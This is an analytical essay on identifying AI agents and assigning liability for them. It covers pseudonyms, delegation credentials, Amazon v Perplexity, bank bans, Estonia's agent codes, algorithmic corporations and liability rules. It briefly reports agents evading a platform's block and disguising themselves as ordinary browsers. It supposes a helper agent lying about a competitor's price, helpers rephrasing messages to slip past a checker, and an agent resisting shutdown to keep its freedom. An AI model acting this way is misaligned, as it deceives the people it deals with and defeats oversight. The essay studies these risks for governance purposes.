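Any record is useless if its subject can drop it and start again. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for internet users in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001). Suppose a fresh identity costs k, and a cheat faces a penalty F that is attached to the old one. The cheat will pay F only if that is cheaper than starting again, so:

most the cheat can lose = the smaller of F and k

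If the cheat gains g and the chance of getting caught is p, the penalty deters only if p × (the smaller of F and k) is greater than g.

For example, suppose a marketplace fines dishonest sellers $10,000, but anyone can open a new account for $5. A scam that earns $100 costs the seller at most $5, even if the marketplace catches every scam, because the seller can abandon the account without paying the fine. Raising the fine to $1 million wouldn't change this. If the marketplace catches half of all scams, a new account would have to cost more than $200 to make the scam unprofitable.

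Sellers who start again under a new name pay the fee and also lose any good history attached to the old account. Friedman and Resnick's "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" shows that distrusting newcomers can deter people from abandoning a bad name. If strangers get worse terms until they have behaved well for a while, anyone who takes a new name has to accept those terms. Honest newcomers have to accept them too, which is the social cost in the title. When names are free, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation.

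AI agents push k towards zero because software can prepare a thousand spare accounts before it needs one, whereas a human fraudster has to run each false identity personally. Distrust of newcomers also works less well, since an agent can build up good histories on hundreds of accounts at once and then misuse the accounts one by one.

Thin identity can solve this problem because a fine on the principal still applies when the agent gets a new key. But the agent must be linked to someone with something to lose. If it is linked only to a shell company that costs a few hundred dollars to set up, k is a few hundred dollars.

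### What a signed credential proves

In "IDs for AI Systems" (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session. They compared this to aviation, which keeps records both for a particular Boeing 747 and for the type. The identifier would link to information such as safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if the instance has to be shut down.

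A delegation credential adds who sent the agent and what it may do. Tobin South and colleagues described one in "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), which extends the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. Their design links three digital tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records the user's permission. For a shopper who wants one lamp for at most $60, such a system could work like this:

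1. The shopper logs in to an identity provider, such as a bank or an email company, and approves the task.
2. The system produces a signed credential. It contains the shopper's name or a code that the provider can trace, the agent's identifier and public key, the permitted purchase, the $60 limit and an expiry date.
3. The agent sends its order to the shop with the credential attached, and signs the order with the private key that matches its public key.
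4. The shop checks that the credential's signatures are genuine, that it has not expired and that nobody has cancelled it. The agent's own signature shows that the sender holds the right key and hasn't merely copied the credential. The shop then compares the order with the limits.
5. If everything matches, the shop accepts the order and keeps the credential as evidence.

An order for ten lamps would fail at the fourth step, before the shop took any money.

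The shop still can't tell whether a dishonest website has tricked the agent into choosing a worthless lamp for $59. It can't tell which model is using the key or whether five instances share it, and the developer may have replaced the model overnight. It also has to trust that the identity provider checked the shopper properly.

A valid credential also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For example, a junior employee may be able to give an agent access to the company's ordering system without having the right to approve the orders. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer that built the product also influence what the agent does,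 but a credential that names only the user doesn't identify them.

Payment companies also want good evidence because they have to settle disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates". If the shopper is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the shopper signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. In a dispute over ten lamps, a cart mandate would show whether the shopper had approved ten. An intent mandate that said only "a nice lamp, under $600 in total" would leave both the number and the choice of lamps open to dispute.

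In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre sought comments on how to identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions back to a human. It also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Fixed identities let agents build up a record, though they are more useful to thieves than temporary ones. The paper's examples were mostly of agents that companies use in their own operations, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it enters. The problem is harder for a shop that receives a stranger's agent, because the shop does not control the agent.

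### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents used such methods at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable browser label and network addresses that sites can check | 7 |
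| Imitate an ordinary Chrome browser and a home or local connection | 6 |
| Cryptographically sign their web requests | 1 |

The exception was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which adds a digital signature to every request it sends. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature identifies the product, while the user's login, if there is one, identifies the customer. A browser label alone is much weaker evidence, because any program can send the same text.

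The index records what developers have published. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may disclose more than their documents suggest. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 developers' entries. The figures are almost a year old, and more agents may sign their requests now.

Website operators can no longer tell whether a visitor is a person, a legitimate agent or a bot that copies content, Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began in July 2026 to sort AI visitors by what they do into three categories: search, training, and agents that act for a person in real time. If a site can tell these visitors apart, it can treat a shopper's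 agent differently from a program that collects training data.

### Amazon v Perplexity

The leading American case on unidentified agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on where to go next. The requests that reach Amazon come from the user's browser.

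Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of its AI agent that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 31 October, a lawyer for Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, saying it had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent.

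On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) also reports Perplexity's position that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges decided that this was the user. They wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of AI agents into criminals. The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and left open whether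 Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

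Amazon already had thin identity in this dispute, at least for the purchases. Comet used the customers' accounts, so Amazon knew whom to charge and where to send the goods. But it had no sign of when software was acting or whose software it was. It needs that information to investigate a fault that affects thousands of accounts at once, or to ask a developer to fix it.

Perplexity has said that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", and a human assistant who shops on the boss's account doesn't normally tell Amazon they are doing so. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery companies, which deal openly with restaurants. Each comparison is partly right. A shopping agent acts for one customer, as a human assistant does, but a single company runs the agents for all its customers and can change how they all behave.

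The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could bring claims against users after the ruling. A shopper might then be held responsible for a developer's decision to hide the agent, even though the shopper didn't know about it.

Amazon has blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, since 20 September. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said that passwords go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them.

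### Banks that turn agents away

American banks have gone further than Amazon. Citigroup doesn't allow outside AI agents to log in to customer accounts or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). JPMorgan Chase has announced a similar block. Citigroup's customers can still let certain services read their account data, but not move money. Bank of America is limiting access until there are procedures for deciding who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

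US banks acted after AI agents had already accessed customer accounts. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes the agents as a threat to online banking security. Some customers give an agent their password, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026).

A shared password is one of the worst forms of identification. The bank's records show only that the customer logged in, so if the agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person, the customer will have trouble proving the agent did it. The password also lets the agent do everything the customer can, even if it only needs to make one payment. A delegation credential would be safer than either a shared password or a complete ban.

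The banks' motives are mixed, though. According to Albu, lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would hurt the banks but help the customers.

### Privacy, and who gets shut out

Identification reduces privacy even when it works. People can now browse online shops without giving their name. If every visit by an agent came with a traceable credential, each shop could keep a record of who had sent it. The company that issues the credentials might see even more, since shops may contact it to check them.

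Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. A shop could apply this principle by letting agents browse anonymously and asking for a credential at the checkout. The credential could carry a code that only the issuer can link to a name, and the issuer would reveal the name only under a court order. Using a different code for each shop would prevent shops from combining their records, but also from warning each other about a dishonest principal.

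Friedman and Resnick suggested a compromise that would also suit agents. An intermediary gives each person one free pseudonym for a particular activity and never replaces it. Encryption prevents the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. A cheat can't start again under a new name, so honest newcomers are no longer mistaken for cheats who have done so. All of a principal's agents in one marketplace could share the pseudonym, so copying an agent wouldn't provide a clean record. The pseudonym protects reputation but doesn't provide thin identity, because a victim couldn't use it to find the principal and sue.

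Identification also makes it easier to keep agents out. A website that accepts only signatures from a few well-known companies excludes a person who runs an open-source agent at home, however well the agent behaves. Someone who can't use a bank's app because of a disability may depend on an agent that the bank blocks. And if shops and banks block agents that identify themselves while agents imitating a Chrome browser get through, developers will learn to disguise their agents.

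A fairer rule might follow how banks treat human helpers. A bank generally lets a daughter with a power of attorney use her parent's account, but not a stranger who merely knows the password. It is reasonable to ask an AI agent for equivalent proof of authority, but refusing every agent regardless of proof is harder to defend on security grounds alone.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a licensed company that starts payments for customers to identify itself to their bank, and the bank may refuse it access to their accounts only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, but a company that offers a payment agent could apply for a licence. Its customers would usually still have to approve each payment, for example with a fingerprint on their phone, so the agent could prepare a payment but couldn't send the money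 alone.

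## Registers, identity codes and legal entities for AI agents

A payment licence identifies the company that offers an agent, but not the person the agent works for. Some governments and scholars therefore want an official record for agents themselves, which could be a register entry, an identity code or a company that the agent runs.

These designs differ in what they record, who answers for it, and what they allow registered and unregistered agents to do. Copies of agents are the hardest part. Suppose a teacher in Tartu, Estonia, who is planning a reunion asks an AI agent to find forty hotel rooms for one night. The agent makes fifty helpers, each of which negotiates with one hotel, and an hour later all the helpers are gone. One of them got a price of €65 a room instead of €90 by inventing a cheaper offer from a competitor, and the teacher booked the forty rooms, so the hotel lost €1,000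 because of the lie.

### What to put on the register

A register of instances would list all fifty helpers. If 100,000 people did the same thing once a day, the register would gain 5 million entries a day, nearly all for software that had stopped running before anyone looked it up. A register of models would need only one entry. Because everyone who uses the model would share that entry, the hotel could learn from it who had trained the helper, but nothing about the teacher.

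The European Union registers AI systems as products. Article 49 of its AI Act requires providers to enter certain high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. An entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Most entries are public, but those for policing and migration go into a restricted section. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. A provider that fails to register can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

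The database would not help the hotel, because an agent that books rooms is not a high-risk system. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but if it made fifty helpers, they would need no entries of their own, since they all run the registered product. If one helper rejected everyone over 50, a rejected applicant could find out who made the product, and a regulator could order a recall. Neither could tell from the database which helper was at fault or what instructions the employer had given that helper.

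That is reasonable for a product register, which is meant to help people find the manufacturer. But the hotel needs a link to the principal, and Estonia's plan is about that link.

### Estonia's agent codes

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal to give AI agents official digital identities. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes how people and companies could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting within a financial limit. They would no longer have to give it access to everything they can do themselves. Gizmodo pointed out that Michal had not explained when the system would start or how the government would enforce it, and that it was unclear which agents it would cover.

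In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves explains that Estonia's plan for AI agents extends a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, and gives agents neither new rights nor legal personhood. Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government and was writing in a personal capacity. Bloomberg's headline was that Estonia would "grant AI bots legal rights", and Ilves writes that nearly all the coverage missed the point.

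Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registries, banks and pharmacies file their records under it. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves describes it as "an address, not a lock". To impersonate someone, a thief would also need their ID card or other means of identification, and the passcodes.

Mandates connect these codes. An accountant files a company's tax return under the accountant's own identity, using rights the company has granted. Each mandate records who gave it, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. The permissions can be very specific, and Ilves could grant more than 191 for tax and customs reporting alone.

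When an accountant logs in for a client, the tax office's system can identify the accountant separately from the client and check what the accountant may do and when that authority expires. If an AI agent uses the client's login, the system can't distinguish it from the client. Ilves describes a design in which the client could request a second code for software. The code would have the same format as a personal code but start with 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register, linked to its owner.

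The code would not belong to any particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, who observed that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. People need one lasting identity they can lend to whatever software they are using.

This is close to the original method of functional equivalence. A mandate shows other people who is acting, with what authority and for how long, and a code for software can do that as well as a code for an accountant. But a mandate to an accountant also names a second person, who can be sued, lose clients and refuse to file a false return. With an agent code, the person who gives the mandate is also the person behind the agent, so the client gets a clear limit on what the agent may do but no second person who might object.

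### From announcement to bill

The plan became narrower over the autumn. The ministry gave other bodies 12 days to comment on its draft law, and practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The first version would have let individuals and companies register agents, and let each person have several. The narrower version lets only individuals register one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further.

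Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) summarizes reporting on the draft plan by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. The strongest criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

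Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, objected that registration alone does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. The draft gave agents an identifier but no such protection. A personal code can safely appear on an invoice because the card and its passcodes protect the owner. If agents have weaker protection and their owners give them broad powers, a thief will attack the agent instead of the card.

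Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the fear that agents would gain personhood, but it doesn't answer Ansper's objection, because if anyone can copy a code into a message, the code can't reliably show whether a person or a machine sent it.

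The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act. The bill needs parliament's approval to become law. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, Деловые ведомости reported the same day in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

An agent code would help the hotel in Tartu. All fifty helpers could presumably write under the teacher's code, so the hotel would know from the start that it was dealing with software, and the authorities could look up whose software it was. The code would not show which helper had lied. That matters little for compensation, because the teacher is the principal of all fifty, but it matters more for prevention, because cancelling the code would stop every agent that uses it, including one about to renew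 the teacher's prescription.

If "one agent each" means one code per person, as in Ilves's account, that code covers all 50 helpers. If it means one running agent per person, 49 of the 50 helpers would have no code, and the limit would mostly affect people who use agents in an ordinary way.

### A company with an AI manager

Estonia's code always leads to a human. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act on the agents too, so they propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would have to own it, but AI agents would run it.

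The arrangement depends on a digital certificate, which the human owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can use it to sign contracts, borrow money or spend the company's funds, and can also pass limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to ask for prices and another to book rooms worth up to €3,000. If an agent acts without the certificate, its action does not legally count as the company's.

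The certificate provides thin identity by linking each official act to the company's owners, who could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented a harm. Thick identity is much harder to provide because nobody can look inside fifty agents and sort them by their goals, but Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to sort themselves.

The argument for A-corps rests on the premise that agents need resources for almost any goal, especially computing power, which they need to run. If agents hold resources through A-corps, an AI manager has a strong reason to protect its company's money. An agent with different goals could spend that money on its own projects, or break the law and leave the company to pay damages. Managers will therefore give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and will audit and test the rest. Some managers will misjudge their agents, and their companies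 will lose money to competitors until they can no longer get computing power. The surviving companies will be those whose agents share the same goals, and they will try to avoid damages in order to keep the resources they need.

The argument is ingenious because a court could fine the company without deciding whether the fifty helpers were one actor or fifty. But human companies have faced similar pressures for centuries, and many profitable ones still have embezzlers and departments that work against each other. Competition removes companies that lose money, but not necessarily those with incoherent goals. It also works slowly, through failures that may hurt other people.

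Agents would also have to be unable to get resources outside the company. A manager that can move funds to an outside account, or use a stranger's computers, has less to lose when the company pays a fine. A helper that exists for an hour has nothing to lose, so its conduct depends on how carefully the manager supervises it.

If the teacher's agent were the manager of an A-corp, the hotel could claim its €1,000 from the company, and the manager would then have a reason to give its next helpers stricter instructions. But the rule about the certificate would first need an exception. The rule makes sense for contracts, since a company should not have to honour a booking that nobody with authority made. The helper's lie was not a contract, however, and if the helper told it without presenting the certificate, the company could argue that it had legally done nothing. A dishonest manager would soon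 learn to have its helpers lie without presenting the certificate. Employers have to pay for some wrongs they never authorised, and A-corps would need a similar rule.

An A-corp is also far too elaborate for one reunion, though it suits longer-running agents. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they also consider legal mandates.

### Checking authority before each act

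The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues presented in November 2026, is meant to stop unauthorised acts before they happen, whereas a register usually helps after something has gone wrong.

In this design, an independent register lists AI systems and data as "legal objects", each tied to at least one identified person or company. Encryption binds a machine-readable legal document to each object so that no one can detach it. The document sets out what the system may do. It can also include a clause incorporating whatever statutes and court decisions apply to an act at the time. Software checks each proposed act against the document. If the principal withdraws the agent's authority, later acts should fail the check.

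Companies restrict which files and services their agents can reach, but those internal rules do little to help the other companies an agent deals with. A shared register would let a hotel, for example, check a stranger's agent without trusting the stranger's software.

How well this works depends on the rule. Suppose the teacher's document allows bookings of up to €3,000 and forbids false statements in negotiations. Software can easily enforce the limit by comparing two numbers. To enforce the ban on false statements, it has to recognise, for example, that a message contains a claim about a competitor's price, and then check whether the competitor made that offer. It might manage this if all fifty helpers stored their quotes in one place, but it couldn't if the supposed offer had come by telephone.

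False alarms also add up. If 50 helpers each send 40 messages, the software has 2,000 to check. If one of those is a lie, software that catches 90% of lies and wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages would probably stop it, but would also block about 20 honest messages. Either a person reviews those 20, which takes time, or the helpers rephrase them until they pass, which teaches the helpers how to get a lie through.

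Even so, this design gives the hotel the most evidence. It also covers copies of an agent, and its records are meant to persist after the agent is gone, so an investigator might be able to identify which helper lied and what permission it was using.

Blycha and colleagues advocate the architecture, but nobody has yet measured its benefits. They list empirical validation among the open questions, and participants outside the framework among its limits. They also predict that without such infrastructure, unregistered agents that can copy themselves are likely to cause broad economic instability. Even if agents need tighter control, this architecture may not be the best way to provide it.

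The four designs compare as follows:

| | EU database | Estonian agent code | Algorithmic corporation | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | A high-risk product | A code tied to one person | A company that AI agents run | An AI system tied to a person or company |
| Who answers for it | The provider | The person | The company, and sometimes its owners | The person or company tied to the system |
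| What happens to copies | The product's entry covers them | They could share the code | The manager gives them permissions | They count as agents, and software checks their acts |
| What registration permits | Sale in the EU | Acting for someone openly as software | Owning property, contracting and suing | Acts that pass the check |
| What the unregistered lack | Lawful sale | Little so far, as registration is optional | The power to bind the company | Access to organisations that insist on registration |

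### Evasion and cost

A register can be useful even if fraudsters don't sign up. Some people don't register their cars, but number plates are still useful because a car without one attracts attention. Blycha and colleagues rely on a similar effect for AI agents. They want organisations to admit only registered agents, and want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy.

The comparison with cars is weaker for agents that imitate an ordinary browser or log in with their owner's password, because others may not recognize them as agents. A hotel that turns away unregistered agents will still answer an agent's email if it seems to come from a human. In practice, registration can be compulsory only where the other party can tell software from people, or where everyone has to prove their identity, as at a bank.

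Estonia has a better approach for honest users because it makes registration useful to them. A careful person has good reason to give an agent a code with narrow powers instead of sharing a password, even if nobody checks the code. This doesn't stop fraudsters, but it makes the remaining unregistered agents easier to investigate.

People might also stay away because registration takes time and money. If registering an agent took an hour and cost €50, a bank would hardly notice, but the teacher would phone the hotels instead. A rule that only registered agents may trade would then favour large companies, which can spread the cost over millions of transactions. The EU avoids most of this by putting the duty on providers, although they may pass the cost on. Estonia could avoid it by issuing codes through the website where people already manage their mandates. With A-corps the cost is harder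 to avoid, since somebody has to form the company, fund it and do its accounts.

It would also help to require a code only for agents that sign contracts above a certain amount. But people could then avoid the requirement by splitting up large jobs, which agents are very good at. If the limit were €1,000, fifty agents could each book €999 worth of rooms, so the law would have to add up the value of all contracts signed by one principal's agents.

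### Surveillance and false assurance

To add up what a principal's agents do, someone has to record it. People contact a bank or a doctor occasionally, but an agent may act for them hundreds of times a day. A register of every act would be a detailed daily record of the principal's finances, health and travel. Estonia's system makes records especially easy to combine, because so many institutions file a person's records under the same number.

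Supporters can reply that a register can hold only the link between a code and its owner, while each hotel or bank keeps its own records of what the agent did. Officials can also be required to have a specific reason to look up the owner. Estonia already lets residents check, for much of their official data, which institutions have consulted it, and could extend this to agent codes. The reply works less well for the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which is meant to evaluate and record every act. Privacy there has to depend on rules about who may read the records and when they are deleted.

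A register can also make people trust an agent too much. Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry in the planned Estonian register would show that a certain person had registered a code, but not that the agent is competent or honest, or that a given message came from it. A hotel manager who sees an official number may still assume that the state has checked the agent, much as customers sometimes assume that a registered company is respectable.

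The best reply is to define strictly what a register entry means and to provide the missing proof separately. A number plate identifies a car's keeper, and few people expect it to show whether the driver is sober. Agent codes are new, so nobody knows what the public will assume they prove. If Estonia issues the codes before it has solved the authentication problem, it will encourage people to trust them more than they should.

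### Companies that absorb the blame

A company run by AI raises the suspicion that its owners want to shift liability to someone else. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, partly because it could let manufacturers escape liability. The European Commission did not pursue the idea.

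An A-corp could serve the same purpose. A travel company could put its most aggressive negotiating agents into an A-corp with €500 in the bank, collect the profits every evening and let the A-corp go bankrupt when hotels sue. Limited liability already allows something similar with human managers, but they can refuse to take part and may end up in court themselves. Software also makes it cheap to set up a thousand such companies.

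Arbel and colleagues reply that the human owners remain identifiable and could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. That would probably cover the travel company, which chose the agents and emptied the account, but not an owner who had taken reasonable care. The law could also require the company to keep a minimum amount of money or post a bond, so that it would have assets to lose.

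Banning A-corps might not prevent companies run by software. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law on limited liability companies might already allow them. Someone would set up a company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, because statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously and warned that strict rules in one place would send founders to another, because states and countries compete for company registrations. An A-corp with named owners is safer than a company with no human behind it.

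### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. A Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws also mention animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that legislators were also thinking about lawsuits on behalf of rivers. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, deals specifically with AI and would prevent an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

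The case for these laws is that responsibility should stay with humans. If software can be a legal person, its maker can blame it, as Air Canada seemed to do with its chatbot. Legislators may also worry that rights are hard to take back once an AI system has them.

Estonia's codes grant no personhood, so they would not conflict with such laws. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture also seems compatible with them, since it treats AI systems as objects that belong under a person's authority. A state that rejects AI personhood entirely could therefore still use a register for most of its functions.

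It is less clear whether the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah rule out A-corps. Defenders can argue that they don't, because the company is the legal person, as every company is, and the software only manages it. Arbel and colleagues also make no claim that AI agents are conscious or deserve rights. A judge might still object that letting software make all of a company's decisions amounts to AI personhood. The Ohio bill would remove the doubt by barring the software from management, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

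States that want to keep A-corps out would also have to decide how to treat those formed elsewhere, because American states generally recognise companies formed in other states. If one state allowed A-corps, a hotel in Utah might receive a booking from one, and a Utah court might then have to decide whether letting the hotel sue the company meant recognising an AI as a person. Refusing would uphold the principle that an AI is not a person, but it would leave the hotel unable to sue the company.

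## Liability and insurance when the agent itself cannot pay

A hotel that wins a case over an agent's lie still has to collect the money from somebody. Employees often cause more damage than they could ever repay, so the law makes their employers liable too. An AI agent cannot pay anything itself, so the employee's half of this arrangement is missing.

### What the employee adds

Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats in Dublin turns off the heating on the coldest night of the year because electricity is expensive. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins €20,000 worth of a tenant's belongings. The tenant can sue the caretaker for carelessness. The tenant can also sue the company that manages the building under the rule of vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees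 well.

In practice, the company or its insurer usually pays the full amount and seldom tries to recover the money from the caretaker. The caretaker's own liability therefore does little to compensate the tenant. It mainly encourages the caretaker to be careful, since someone who could lose a job and a good reference has a reason to ask before turning off the boiler.

If an AI agent runs the heating, it has no savings, job or reference to lose. Kolt adds that penalties may be aimed at the wrong problem, because human agents often cause harm through disloyalty and AI agents often cause it through incompetence. A fine would not teach a heating agent about frost. (The agents that invented budget ceilings in Gervais and Nay's negotiations are a different matter.)

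A developer could try to build an agent that cares about money, and the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose relies on agents having resources they want to protect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent looking after its own funds has a conflict of interest with whoever it works for, which is the problem agency law is meant to solve. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

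### Less control, less liability

If the agent has no reason to be careful, the law has to give one to the people behind it. An obvious way is to make whoever controls the agent pay, but this can backfire.

A company is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as an outside plumber, because it doesn't direct how the plumber works. In a passage Kolt quotes, Oliver applies the same logic to software. The more autonomous an agent, the less likely its principal is to be liable, so operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

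Companies are generally not liable for the mistakes of independent contractors. To decide whether this exemption applies, courts usually ask whether the company had the right to control the work, even if it never used that right. A company that never opened an AI agent's settings could therefore still be liable. The exemption is harder to rule out when the company rents a sealed agent that only the developer can adjust. If a landlord's plumber harms a tenant, the tenant can sue the plumber, who usually has insurance. If the landlord gets the same exemption for an AI agent, the tenant can't sue the landlord and has no one to sue in its place.

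Kolt would ask instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Relevant evidence includes who could see the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and expertise to reduce the risk. In Dublin, the management company knew the building and could have fitted a €50 frost alarm, while the developer could have tested the agent in cold weather and probably has more money. The test doesn't settle who should be liable when one party could have prevented the harm and another can pay for it. One solution is to let the tenant claim the full amount from either party and let the two divide the cost, as courts often do when two parties cause the same damage.

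Kolt also borrows a rule from the American restatement of agency law, under which principals are liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. This reverses Oliver's loophole by making neglect to control the agent a reason for liability. But the restatement limits the rule to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents that behave unpredictably.

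Another rule in the restatement holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. Kolt warns that if specialised AI agents had to meet a higher standard than general-purpose ones, large developers might stop making them and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for safety. Courts could avoid this by basing the standard on the job, so that any agent sold for running boilers would have to account for frost.

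### One burst pipe, four rules

Who pays for the tenant's belongings depends on which rule applies and on what went wrong:

| | The company skipped the frost alarm | The developer missed a flaw that ordinary tests would have shown | Both took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company | The developer | Nobody, so the tenant bears the loss |
| Vicarious liability, by analogy with the caretaker | The company | The company | The company |
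| Product liability | The developer, if the agent was also defective | The developer | The developer, if the agent was still defective |
| Strict liability for deployers | The company | The company | The company |

Under negligence, the tenant has to find out who was careless, and may need an expert to examine the agent's logs and tests.

Vicarious liability spares the tenant this work. If a human caretaker had turned off the heating that night, the caretaker would have been careless and the company would have to pay. Applying the same rule to software would ensure that the tenant is no worse off when the company replaces a person with software, which is a good argument for doing so. The obstacle is that, as O'Keefe points out, the employee must first have committed a wrong.

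Product liability makes the manufacturer pay. The EU's 2024 directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that come on the market after 9 December 2026. The tenant has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the tenant shows that it is likely. Blycha and colleagues note that the assessment takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A developer can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

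The directive covers injuries, private property and private data. The tenant could therefore claim for the sofa, but companies cannot claim under the directive, so the management company could not recover the cost of its flooded office, nor could the hotel in Tartu recover its losses. The hotel's claim would also fail because it lost only money, and most of the harm an office agent can do is purely financial. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

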